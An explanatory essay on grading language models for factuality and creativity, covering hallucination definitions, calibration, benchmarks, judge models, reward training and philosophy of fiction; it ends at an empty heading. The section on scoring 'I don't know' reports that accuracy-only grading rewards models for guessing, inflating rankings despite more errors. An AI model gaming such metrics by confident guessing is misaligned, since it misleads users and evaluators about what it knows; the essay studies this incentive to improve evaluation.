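# Factuality and creativity in grading language models

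## What do factuality and creativity mean when a language model is graded?

Language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and write answers to prompts, the requests people type in. Researchers and developers grade those answers, partly to compare models and partly to train better ones. Two of the qualities they grade are factuality, which is how far the claims in a text agree with the world, and creativity, which means roughly that a text is both new and good. The same answer can do well on one and badly on the other, so evaluations often score them separately.

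Suppose a parent asks for a short story that teaches a six-year-old why the sky is blue. One model writes about a girl who asks her grandfather. He explains that sunlight is a mixture of colors and that air scatters blue light much more than red, so blue light reaches her eyes from every part of the sky. The story is accurate but dull. Another model writes about a glass giant, ashamed of having no color, who bends over the sea each morning until the blue soaks into him. This story is original and funny, and a child would ask for it again, but it ends by telling the child that the sky is really blue because it reflects the ocean. That is false, since the sky is just as blue over the Sahara. Anyone who gives each story a single grade has to decide how much charm makes up for a wrong explanation, and the parent, who sees only the grade, can't tell how the two were weighed.

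### Factuality, completeness, faithfulness and calibration

To grade factuality, researchers usually split an answer into small claims and check each one against reliable sources. Precision is the share of claims the sources support. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on training models to write accurate long answers, defines it as S / (S + N), where S is the number of supported claims and N is the number of unsupported ones.

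A model can get high precision by writing very little. "The sky is blue because of the air" makes one true claim, so its precision is 1. Researchers therefore also measure completeness, or recall, which is how much of what a good answer should contain is present. Nobody can list every fact that belongs in an open-ended answer, so a common shortcut is to set a target number K and divide the number of supported claims by K, with a ceiling of 1. Researchers then combine precision P and recall R using their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). With K set at 10, an answer with eight supported claims and two unsupported ones gets 0.8, while the one-line answer about the sky gets 0.18.

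Such counts treat all facts alike. If the giant story also mentions nine true things about tides and sunrises, its precision is 0.9, even though the one false claim concerns what the parent wanted taught. *Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses this by weighting the facts in its reference list by relevance and salience. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that a flat list of facts, even a weighted one, cannot represent the order and grouping that a good answer needs.

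Faithfulness, by contrast, is how well the source supplied with the prompt supports a text, whether or not that source is true. If the parent had pasted in an old picture book in which the sky mirrors the sea, the giant story would be faithful but false, and the grandfather story would be true but unfaithful.

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. A model that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if its confidence is low enough to match. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a model on 87 open research problems in mathematics. Its average stated chance of success was 0.617, but it solved only about a tenth of them, though it tended to give higher chances to the problems it did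 solve. On more ordinary tasks, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. Among the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

### Hallucination

In everyday use, a hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement by a model. Researchers often define the term more narrowly, but they disagree on the definition, so a reported "hallucination rate" means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

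In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. They asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the term to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarization then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. The term came to cover fluent text that is wrong about the world only later.

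Liu and colleagues illustrate the confusion over what counts as a hallucination with a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation specify what counts as true, how much of it is available to the model, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. A text then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under that specification. Claims that nobody can settle are labeled "unknown" and do not count as errors.

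Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) separate factuality from hallucination in *HalluLens*. They define factuality as agreement with the world, and hallucination as inconsistency with either the model's training data (extrinsic hallucination) or the text it is given (intrinsic hallucination). For example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 might name Tokyo, in 2021, as the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris Games that answer is false, but it isn't a hallucination because it is consistent with the training data. If a model is given a document in which the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and is asked where they took place according to the document, answering "Paris" is a hallucination even though the Games were really held there.

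The distinction is useful for engineers, because a model that makes things up needs a different fix from one whose information is old. It is harder to apply from outside, because few people know what went into a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues themselves have to assume that it includes Wikipedia. In their scheme, a claim is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, and many web pages say that the sky is blue because it reflects the ocean. The giant story could therefore pass this kind of hallucination test and still misinform the child, so the test doesn't answer the parent's question, which is about factuality.

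### Creativity as novelty plus value

Psychologists' standard definition of creativity, as Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger worded it in 2012, is that "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness" (quoted in Abraham (2023), *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*). Other authors write "novel" for original, and "useful", "valuable" or "appropriate" for effective. Both parts are needed. A meaningless string of letters can be new, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023) points out, but nobody would praise it as creative. A convincing forgery of the *Mona Lisa* takes talent but has no originality.

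The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, distinguishes psychological creativity, where an idea is new to the person who has it, from historical creativity, where nobody has had the idea before. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but it is new to the girl, so it counts as psychological creativity. A language model has very probably been trained on *Macbeth*, so a grader can't assume the comparison is new to it. Graders of models therefore tend to measure novelty against something they can inspect, such as a set of known solutions or whatever part of the training text they can trace. Boden adds a third condition for creativity, that the idea be surprising.

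Whether a creative thing must have value is more disputed. Philosophers give the example of an ingenious torture device, which seems creative but has no value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Berys Gaut replies that a creative thing need only be good of its kind, so the device need only be good *as* a method of torture. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reject even that condition. They argue that a new device that kills its victim too fast is bad at torturing but may still be creative. Some psychologists would drop the value condition because judgments of value change over time. Abraham keeps a second condition but prefers "satisfying" to "effective", so that it can apply to the creator's experience as well as the audience's.

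Dropping value as a criterion for creativity looks like a mistake when grading language models. According to Abraham, early creativity researchers warned that rare answers can come from ignorance, randomness or delusion. For example, a model that knows no physics will produce unusual explanations of the sky, and a grader that looked only at novelty would count them as creative.

### Diversity, fluency and randomness

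Kalai and colleagues describe a language model as a probability distribution over text. Most models generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. This process is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce different stories.

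Temperature is a setting that changes how likely each token is to be chosen. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.8 and "shy" 0.2 after "The sky was". At T = 1, these probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, "blue" rises to 0.94, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.67. At T = 0, by convention, the software always chooses the most likely token.

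A higher temperature usually increases diversity, which is how much several outputs for one prompt differ from each other. Diversity is different from novelty, though the two are easy to confuse. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores quality, novelty and diversity separately. For example, a model that answers every request for a story about the sky with the same glass giant may be novel but has almost no diversity. Stories in which a hundred different grandfathers, aunts and schoolteachers all give the same lecture have some diversity but little novelty.

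Fluency can mean two things. In older psychological tests, it is the number of relevant ideas a person comes up with. Hou and colleagues use it to mean the ability to produce coherent, well-formed responses, and count it toward quality. In either sense, fluent answers can be completely unoriginal or wrong.

Randomness is not enough either. Boden compares it to shaking marbles in a bag, and argues that people value a chance combination of ideas only if some intelligible link connects them. Story ratings give some evidence for this. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected human ratings of 200 short stories, half written by people and half by models, and compared them with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text's tokens are to a language model. Less predictable stories got slightly lower ratings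 on almost every quality. The correlations were weak (the strongest, for effectiveness, was −0.23), so they do not show that predictability makes a story good, but they are evidence against using unpredictability as a measure of creativity.

### When being correct is part of being creative

Creativity research also distinguishes two ways of thinking. Divergent thinking produces many different ideas, as when someone lists unusual uses for a bottle. Convergent thinking finds an answer that fits the problem's constraints. Some creativity tests rely on convergent thinking. In one, a person sees "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" and has to find the one word that goes with all three, "cheese".

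*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to models, and its measures show how correctness can become part of a creativity score. In its programming test, convergent creativity is the share of programs that pass every test case and avoid the forbidden techniques. Divergent creativity is the share of a program's techniques that do not appear in a collection of human solutions, whether or not the program runs. In its story-writing test, convergent creativity is coherence multiplied by the share of instructions that the story follows, so factual accuracy affects the score only if an instruction requires it.

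The definitions of factuality and creativity overlap in some tasks but not in others. When creativity is judged partly by value, and value includes being correct, a model that makes fewer errors will look more creative for that reason alone. If a study of such a task finds that the two scores rise together, part of that correlation comes from how it defined creativity.

Gaut's phrase "good of its kind" helps in judging the sky story. The parent asked for a story that teaches, and such a story is worse if it teaches something false. If the parent had asked for a bedtime story, the glass giant and his borrowed blue would have done no harm, because fiction may invent things that a lesson may not. But a grader who counts truth in the teaching story's creativity score and also scores its factuality penalizes the ocean claim twice. There may be good reasons to do that, but it should be a deliberate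 choice, and readers of the scores should know about it.

### Rubrics, judges and rewards

Graders often write such choices into a rubric, a list of criteria, usually with weights. A rubric for the sky story might give 5 points for a correct explanation, 3 for originality and 2 for language that a six-year-old can follow. The grandfather story then gets 7 and the giant story 5. If the weights for correctness and originality were swapped, the giant story would win 7 to 5.

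The aggregation rule turns the separate scores into one number. Adding up points allows a high score on one criterion to make up for a low score on another, which is called compensation. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, object that under addition an airplane built of cinderblocks could get a high creativity score on originality alone. A gate is stricter because an answer gets no credit for its other qualities unless it meets a required criterion. With a gate on correctness, the giant story gets zero under either set of weights.

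Human graders are slow and expensive, so language models called judges now do much of the grading of other models' output. The judge receives the answer, usually with a rubric, and returns a score. Judges can grade thousands of stories, but their scores may not match those of human readers. In the experiment by Tutone and colleagues, the judge gave every model-written story 5 out of 5 for creativity, while human readers gave the same stories an average of 3.27.

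Developers can also use the scores to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more probable. The reward can come from a judge with a rubric. If that judge scores the glass giant highly and misses the claim about the ocean, training makes both more likely.

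## Why are the two scored separately, and with what tests?

Evaluators score factuality and creativity separately mainly because the two need different evidence. A grader can check an explanation of why the sky is blue against a reference book, but has to judge the originality of a story about a glass giant by comparing it with other stories or asking readers. Researchers have therefore built separate tests for each, and the factuality tests are more reliable.

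### Short questions with known answers

The simplest factuality tests use short questions, each with one answer that the test's makers have looked up. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 such questions, including one about the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Another model compares the tested model's answer with the stored one and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. In September 2025 Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions from which they had removed wrong reference answers and near-duplicates. When the set was released, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 55.6, on a measure that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over the questions a model attempted.

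Accuracy alone can mislead because it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from unanswered questions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran SimpleQA on two OpenAI models. The older o4-mini got 20.6 percent of the questions right and 76.8 percent wrong, and didn't answer the other 2.6 percent. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and only 20.8 percent wrong, because it didn't answer 63.2 percent. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

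### How the score for "I don't know" changes behavior

Accuracy scoring gives "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score. A random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so on average even that scores higher than "I don't know". In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its wording suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with errors.

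They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, for example, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) The table shows the expected score from answering at four thresholds. Wherever the number is negative, the model does better by saying "I don't know".

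| Chance of being right | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Models respond to such instructions. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini in 2026 that there was no penalty and it should make its best guess, its share of non-answers fell from 63.2 to 1.5 percent. Its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2 percent under the same instructions, and its errors rose to 76.7 percent. So o4-mini had scored higher on the original test because it guessed more often, rather than because of greater knowledge.

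The scoring rule can also determine whether a developer keeps a safeguard against errors. In the same paper, four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, answered each SimpleQA question twice, and software replaced the answers with "I don't know" if they disagreed. This lowered every model's accuracy, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When each error carried a penalty of one point, the same safeguard raised every model's score, and GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

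No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a weight limit for an elevator. They also concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use.

AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its main score is an index from −100 to 100 that wrong answers lower and refusals do not. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. In a 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, from before that autumn's new models, Claude Fable 5 led with an index of 43 and an accuracy of 65 percent. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 22 percent of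 the questions wrong.

The same ranking includes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1 percent, presumably because it declined to answer nearly every question it could not answer correctly. It is probably not the most useful source of facts, so a single measure of factuality can leave out what a user needs to know. Raschka reports that the company's overall Intelligence Index counts accuracy and hallucination separately, with accuracy on AA-Omniscience making up 10 percent of the total and avoiding hallucination 5 percent.

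### Long answers, checked claim by claim

A long answer has no single correct version to compare it with, so graders usually measure its precision. A model first splits the answer into claims small enough to be either true or false. For example, "Air scatters blue light more than red, which is why sunsets are red" contains one claim about scattering and another about sunsets. Software then searches the web for evidence on each claim, and a judge decides whether the evidence supports it. This method can catch a false claim anywhere in the answer if the search finds good evidence, but it can't detect missing facts.

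In August 2026, *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* introduced GAMUT, a benchmark that starts instead from what a complete answer should contain. Its 1,813 questions are about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. One asks what dish is in the picture, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it. A model drafted a list of requirements for each question, human annotators corrected it, and fixed rules turned the list into pass-or-fail checks, about 15 per question. When many answers are acceptable, a check might require at least two dishes from a list of seven, and when order matters, a separate check covers the order of the steps.

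For each check, the judge decides whether the answer meets it (M), partially meets it (P), is missing the content (S) or contradicts it (C). With the letters standing for the number of each verdict, the score is

(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C).

Suppose an answer meets five of six checks. If it leaves out the sixth fact, it scores 5/6, or 0.83. If it gets the sixth fact wrong, it scores (5 − 2) / (5 + 2), or 0.43. Compared with a perfect answer, an omission lowers the score by 0.17 and a contradiction lowers it by 0.57. In this example, including the sixth fact raises the expected score only if the fact is more than about 71 percent likely to be right, so the formula works much like one of Kalai's thresholds. The benchmark applies the formula separately to essential, valuable and background facts, and weights the results at 60, 30 and 10 percent.

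Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 14 models on GAMUT, with 58.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted fewer checks (2.6 percent against 4.1) but scored only 53.1 because it left out more. GPT-4o also contradicted fewer checks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but scored 34.2 against 51.8 because its answers were missing more than half of the required content. A test of precision alone could have ranked each pair in the opposite order. However, GAMUT doesn't penalize false statements unrelated to its checks, so a thorough evaluation of long answers would use both methods.

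Google's FACTS Leaderboard, released in December 2025, combines four tests in which models answer questions from memory, with a search engine, from a supplied document, and about an image. Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with an overall score of 68.8 percent. The document test measures faithfulness and the memory test measures factuality, so the overall score can't show which of the two a model is good at.

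### How researchers score creativity

The most direct way to measure creativity is to ask people to judge it. In the experiment by Tutone and colleagues, readers rated short stories on 11 qualities, including originality, surprise and value, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Such ratings are slow to collect, so researchers also use three main kinds of automatic measure.

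One test uses a judge with a rubric. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had a judge rate stories from 1 to 5 on their background, logic, development and originality. The judge can assess a story's idea as well as its wording, but its ratings may reflect its own preferences.

Another test, the Creativity Index, compares a story's wording with existing text. It searches a very large collection of web text for the story's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) and calculates what share of the story's words belong to runs that appear nowhere in the collection. It repeats this for several values of n and averages the results. "The sky is blue because it reflects the ocean" would score low because many people have written it, but the same false claim in new words would score high, as would nonsense.

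The third kind looks at many outputs together. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Sen, Chun and colleagues, 2026) uses semantic entropy, which is higher when a model's outputs cover more meanings and are spread more evenly among them. The paper separately scores whether the outputs fulfill the task.

CreativityPrism, a benchmark by Hou and colleagues, combines eight existing tasks, including listing unusual uses for a bottle, writing stories and solving programming problems. It groups 17 measures into quality, novelty and diversity. Quality means how well the outputs do what the task requires, which for a program includes whether it runs and solves the problem.

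Hou and colleagues scaled every measure from 0 to 1, then averaged each of the three qualities separately, within each task and across tasks. Of the 17 models they tested, the largest led the smaller open models by about 15 percent in creative writing and in logical reasoning, but had no significant advantage in tasks such as the bottle test. Novelty scores often correlated weakly or negatively with the other scores. A model's rank for "creativity" therefore depends heavily on which measure an evaluator picks.

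### How well the creativity measures agree

Lu and colleagues tested whether common measures could distinguish creative examples from uncreative ones. They used stories by people and by models, unusual and conventional solutions to practical problems, and research papers that a conference had accepted or rejected. In each pair below, the first number is the average for the examples they labeled creative, and it should be the higher of the two if the measure is good. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the words.

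| Examples | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (human / model) | 0.72 / 0.53 | 7.03 / 7.36 | 2.69 / 2.02 |
| Solutions (unusual / conventional) | 0.76 / 0.75 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 3.02 / 2.60 |
| Papers (accepted / rejected) | 0.71 / 0.71 | 8.62 / 8.50 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

The Creativity Index separated the stories clearly but not the other two groups. Perplexity differed slightly in the wrong direction for stories and solutions. The judge did better, but it did not distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones. When it graded the same example three times, its verdicts were consistent only 40 percent of the time. Changing the range of word-run lengths, an arbitrary setting in the Creativity Index, could double the gap between two cases.

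The labels in this experiment are also questionable. Annotators who picked the more creative example from random pairs agreed with the labels 73 percent of the time. Treating every human story as creative and every model's story as uncreative is especially doubtful. In a study by Tutone and colleagues, readers who did not know who had written each story rated human stories 3.16 out of 5 for creativity on average and models' stories 3.27, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Creativity Index may therefore have detected whether a human or a model wrote the stories in Lu's test, rather than how creative they were.

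Tutone and colleagues compared the automatic measures with their readers' ratings. The Creativity Index had a correlation of only 0.07 with readers' creativity ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. A judge did somewhat better on the human-written stories, with a correlation of 0.23 for creativity, but its surprise ratings had essentially no relation to readers' (0.01). The judge also seemed to apply a different standard of creativity, since its creativity ratings followed its elaboration ratings most closely, while readers' creativity ratings went more with novelty, originality and surprise.

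These results come from short stories and may not hold for other tasks. Hou and colleagues checked each of their judges against trained human annotators and report much closer agreement than earlier automatic evaluations achieved. A judge may do well on a narrow question with a clear rubric but badly when rating a whole story for creativity.

Factuality judges look far more consistent than creativity judges. On GAMUT, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all 14 models in the same order, with scores within 1.8 points of each other. This comparison slightly favors factuality, because averaging GAMUT scores over 1,813 questions smooths out disagreements about single answers, while Tutone's correlations concern individual stories. Two judges can also make the same mistake. A third judge, Qwen3-VL 235B, gave scores 4 to 11 points higher, though its ranking was broadly the same. Still, a GAMUT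 judge can check answers against a written list of facts, and a judge of creativity has nothing comparable.

### What an average would hide

This difference in reliability is a good reason to keep the scores separate. Suppose that regrading the same answers typically changes the creativity score by 10 points and the factuality score by 1, and so changes their average by about 5. If a developer improves factuality by 4 points, the average rises by only 2, which is too little to tell whether anything has changed. The separate factuality score would show the improvement clearly.

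An average also hides which quality a model is better at. A model with 90 for factuality and 50 for creativity gets the same average, 70, as one with 50 and 90. A hospital that needs leaflets for patients should choose the accurate model, and a novelist looking for plot ideas might prefer the inventive one. With both scores, each of them can decide how much either quality matters instead of accepting the evaluator's weights, which may suit neither. When an average falls, developers also can't tell from it whether the new version makes more things up or has become less creative.

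### The objection that qualities interact

Some researchers think splitting quality into parts is a mistake. In *QUIET*, Zou and Xu (2026) object to rubrics that score each quality independently and add up the results. Adding the scores assumes that a quality contributes the same amount whatever the rest of the work is like. In a companion paper, *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026), they argue that this is false of fiction, where a character's psychology shapes the plot, the plot limits the tone, and the tone affects the theme. They also cite the psychologist Samuel Messick for the point that a fixed list of qualities will miss any merit its makers did not foresee.

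The sky story could easily have such an interaction. Suppose the glass giant turns red every evening because the low sun shines through more air, which scatters most of the blue light away before it reaches him. The correct physics then supplies the plot's best surprise. A grader who scores accuracy and originality separately might give the same two marks to a story that tacks a correct paragraph onto an unrelated joke, though most readers would prefer the story whose science and plot depend on each other.

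Zou and Xu are right about adding, but their own test shows that separate measurement can survive the objection. In QUIET, a model fills 10 to 20 blanks in a story, and each blank has a requirement, such as explaining what is wrong with the main character. The judge scores how well the text meets the requirement and, separately, how surprising it is. The formula is

requirement × (1 + surprise).

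Text that fully meets the requirement and has a surprise score of 0.6 gets 1.6, but text that ignores the requirement gets 0, however surprising it is. The judge measured the two qualities separately, but how much surprise adds to the final score depends on how well the text meets the requirement. Evaluators can therefore score the qualities separately and combine them by a rule other than addition.

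A better formula does not make the judgments more reliable. The judges in QUIET agreed poorly, scoring 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Replacing the six-point scale with a three-point one made almost no difference.

Zou and Xu also draw a comparison with statistics, where knowing how each of two quantities varies does not show how they vary together. This is a problem for scores that describe a whole model. If half of a model's answers are accurate and half are original, they might be the same half, or no answer might be both. Evaluators can largely solve this by publishing both scores for every answer, so anyone can count the answers that did well on both, or by using tests that require both qualities at once. Separate scores still won't capture how the giant's red evenings tie the science to the plot. Readers' overall ratings, reported as a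 third score, could capture some of that.

The objection is much stronger against dividing creativity into parts than against scoring factuality on its own. It is true that air scatters blue light more than red, whether the story containing that fact is good or bad. But a grader does need the story to decide which sentences to check. The giant soaking up the sea is fiction and needs no evidence, while the closing line should be checked because it tells the child why the sky is really blue, which is a claim about the world.

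## When does a false statement in a creative text count as an error?

A false statement in a creative text counts as an error if the text presents it as true or if it breaks the story's own rules. Most false statements in fiction, such as those about the glass giant soaking up the sea, do neither. Philosophers have tried to explain why such statements are harmless, and AI developers make a similar distinction when they describe how their models should behave.

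### Searle: fiction as pretended assertion

Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compares a newspaper report with the opening of a novel. The reporter, Eileen Shanahan, wrote that a group of officials had rejected an idea of President Nixon's. The novelist, Iris Murdoch, wrote that a lieutenant named Andrew Chase-White was pottering in a garden near Dublin in April 1916. Both use words in their ordinary senses, but only Shanahan makes an assertion. That commits her to its truth and to believing it, she must be able to give evidence for it, and it shouldn't be something her readers obviously know already. If the officials never rejected the idea, she made a mistake, and if she knew they hadn't, she lied. Murdoch has none of these obligations, so she made no mistake if the lieutenant never existed.

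Searle concludes that Murdoch is pretending to make assertions. She pretends as someone playing charades pretends to be Nixon, without intending to deceive, whereas an impostor might pretend to be Nixon to get into the White House. Writers and readers share conventions that suspend the usual obligations of assertion without changing what the words mean.

On this account, the author's intentions, rather than anything in the wording, make a text fiction, since the same sentence could open a novel or a memoir. People disagree about whether language models have intentions, but a grader can usually look at the request instead. A grader that sees the answer without the prompt may be unable to tell whether it contains errors.

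A work of fiction can also contain real assertions. *Anna Karenina* begins with a remark about happy and unhappy families. Searle takes this to be Tolstoy's genuine opinion, and so part of the novel but not part of the story. He says the same of the explicit moral at the end of a children's story. The giant story's closing line about the real sky is the same kind of claim.

To find out what an author is committed to, Searle asks "what counts as a mistake". If Sherlock Holmes walks from Baker Street to Paddington Station by a geographically impossible route, Conan Doyle has made a mistake, because the stories are set in the real London. Inventing Dr. Watson is not a mistake. An author's commitments also vary with the genre. Readers of *Slaughterhouse-Five* accept a microsecond trip to an invisible planet, but the same trip would not fit in a Holmes story.

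The main objection to Searle's view is that pretending to assert something is not enough to make a story. García-Carpintero, in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, cites the philosopher Gregory Currie's point that someone might pretend to assert things just to illustrate an idiotic line of reasoning. He also discusses a story by Julio Cortázar in which a man reads a novel whose events lead to his own murder. No narrator who knows the facts could plausibly be reporting this, but readers understand it because Cortázar is inviting them to imagine it. Critics therefore say that storytelling is a separate kind of act, an invitation to imagine something. Bergman and Franzén (2022), in *The force of fictional discourse*, call this the make-believe view.

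Searle had already argued against the idea that storytelling is a special speech act. The meaning of a sentence generally determines which act a speaker performs with it, so if sentences in stories performed a different act, they would need different meanings, and readers would have to relearn the language. This argument seems hasty, because "You're leaving tomorrow" can be a prediction or an order without any change in what the words mean. Searle has a better answer to Currie's example. He requires that the author intend to invoke the conventions of fiction, which a person mocking a bad argument doesn't, but this requirement still doesn't explain Cortázar's story.

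A grader doesn't have to choose between these views, because on both of them the author isn't claiming that the invented events happened. But the make-believe view is useful when a passage is puzzling, because it suggests asking what the reader is supposed to imagine.

### Lewis: what is true in a story

Claims about invented things can still be right or wrong. It is right, in some sense, that Holmes lives in Baker Street and wrong that he lives in Oxford. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, explains this with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. He considers the worlds in which someone tells the Holmes stories as known fact. A claim is true in the stories if it is true in all of those worlds that differ least from our own.

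Because the worlds must differ as little as possible from ours, we can work out much of what a story leaves unsaid. Conan Doyle never mentions that Holmes has two nostrils, but it is true in the stories, since a world in which he had three would differ from ours for no reason. García-Carpintero adds that in the stories it takes longer to walk from Baker Street to Waterloo than to Paddington. The stories leave other questions open, such as whether Inspector Lestrade has type O blood, because he has it in some of the nearest worlds and not in others.

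Lewis also offers a second version, which replaces our world with the world as the story's original community believed it to be. Suppose a tale never mentions what the sky is made of, and comes from people who thought it was a solid dome. The sky in the tale is air on the first version and a dome on the second. A grader faces the same choice when a user asks for an entry in the style of a medieval bestiary. The second version probably suits that request better, since the user wanted an animal that behaves as medieval readers expected.

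Contradictions are a serious problem for this account. Watson has a single war wound, which is in his shoulder in one passage and in his leg in another. There is no possible world in which all of this is known fact. With no worlds to check, every statement is true in the stories on this account, including that Holmes is not a detective.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, replies that readers can divide an inconsistent story into consistent fragments. A statement is then true in the story if it is true in at least one fragment. So it is true that Watson was wounded in the shoulder and true that he was wounded in the leg, but not that he was wounded in both. Lewis had earlier required a statement to be true in every fragment, but came to think this lost too much of what the author had explicitly written.

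According to García-Carpintero, Currie finds the choice between these two rules arbitrary. García-Carpintero thinks that Lewis chose correctly, but that the reason has to come from what the author meant readers to imagine, and that the idea of pretended reporting can't supply that reason. Some stories depend on their contradictions, and the method of fragments doesn't help much with those stories. Lewis suggests that the hardest cases are meant to defeat any attempt to work out what is true in them.

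### How developers draw the line

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, makes a distinction much like Searle's. Its honesty norms apply only to sincere assertions, in which Claude puts a claim forward as true in its own voice. They do not cover performative assertions, which both sides understand do not express the speaker's own views. Claude is therefore not lying when it brainstorms, lists counterarguments, writes a persuasive essay or plays a role at a user's request, even if some of what it writes is false.

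Anthropic treats some factual questions in a similar way. If a user asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the card without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. The context makes clear that the answer is about the practice of tarot, and the user can ask Claude whether tarot works.

These norms concern whether the model was honest, not whether the text is accurate. Suppose a user asks for a persuasive letter to a newspaper in favor of a new bridge, and the model writes that the old one carries 40,000 cars a day when the real number is 14,000. Everyone expects such a letter to be one-sided, so the model need not believe the bridge is a good idea. But the newspaper's readers will take the traffic figure as a fact, so a factuality grader should mark it wrong.

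The figure may not even be performative under Anthropic's definition, which requires both speakers to know that an assertion is a performance. The user who asked for the letter probably believes the figure. Also, whether Claude should help someone deceive a third party is covered by Anthropic's rules on avoiding harm rather than its honesty norms. A model can therefore follow the honesty norms and still write something it shouldn't.

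In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values, including honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By that wording, a narrator's inventions don't seem dishonest, because they are not claims about the model's own knowledge or actions. But a model that made up a quotation and said it had found it in an archive would violate the value.

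Another of the five values is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America reports that this part of the Spec has a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want, which should help when it is unclear whether a user wants a story or an explanation. The change in practice may be small, since Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

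### A procedure for graders

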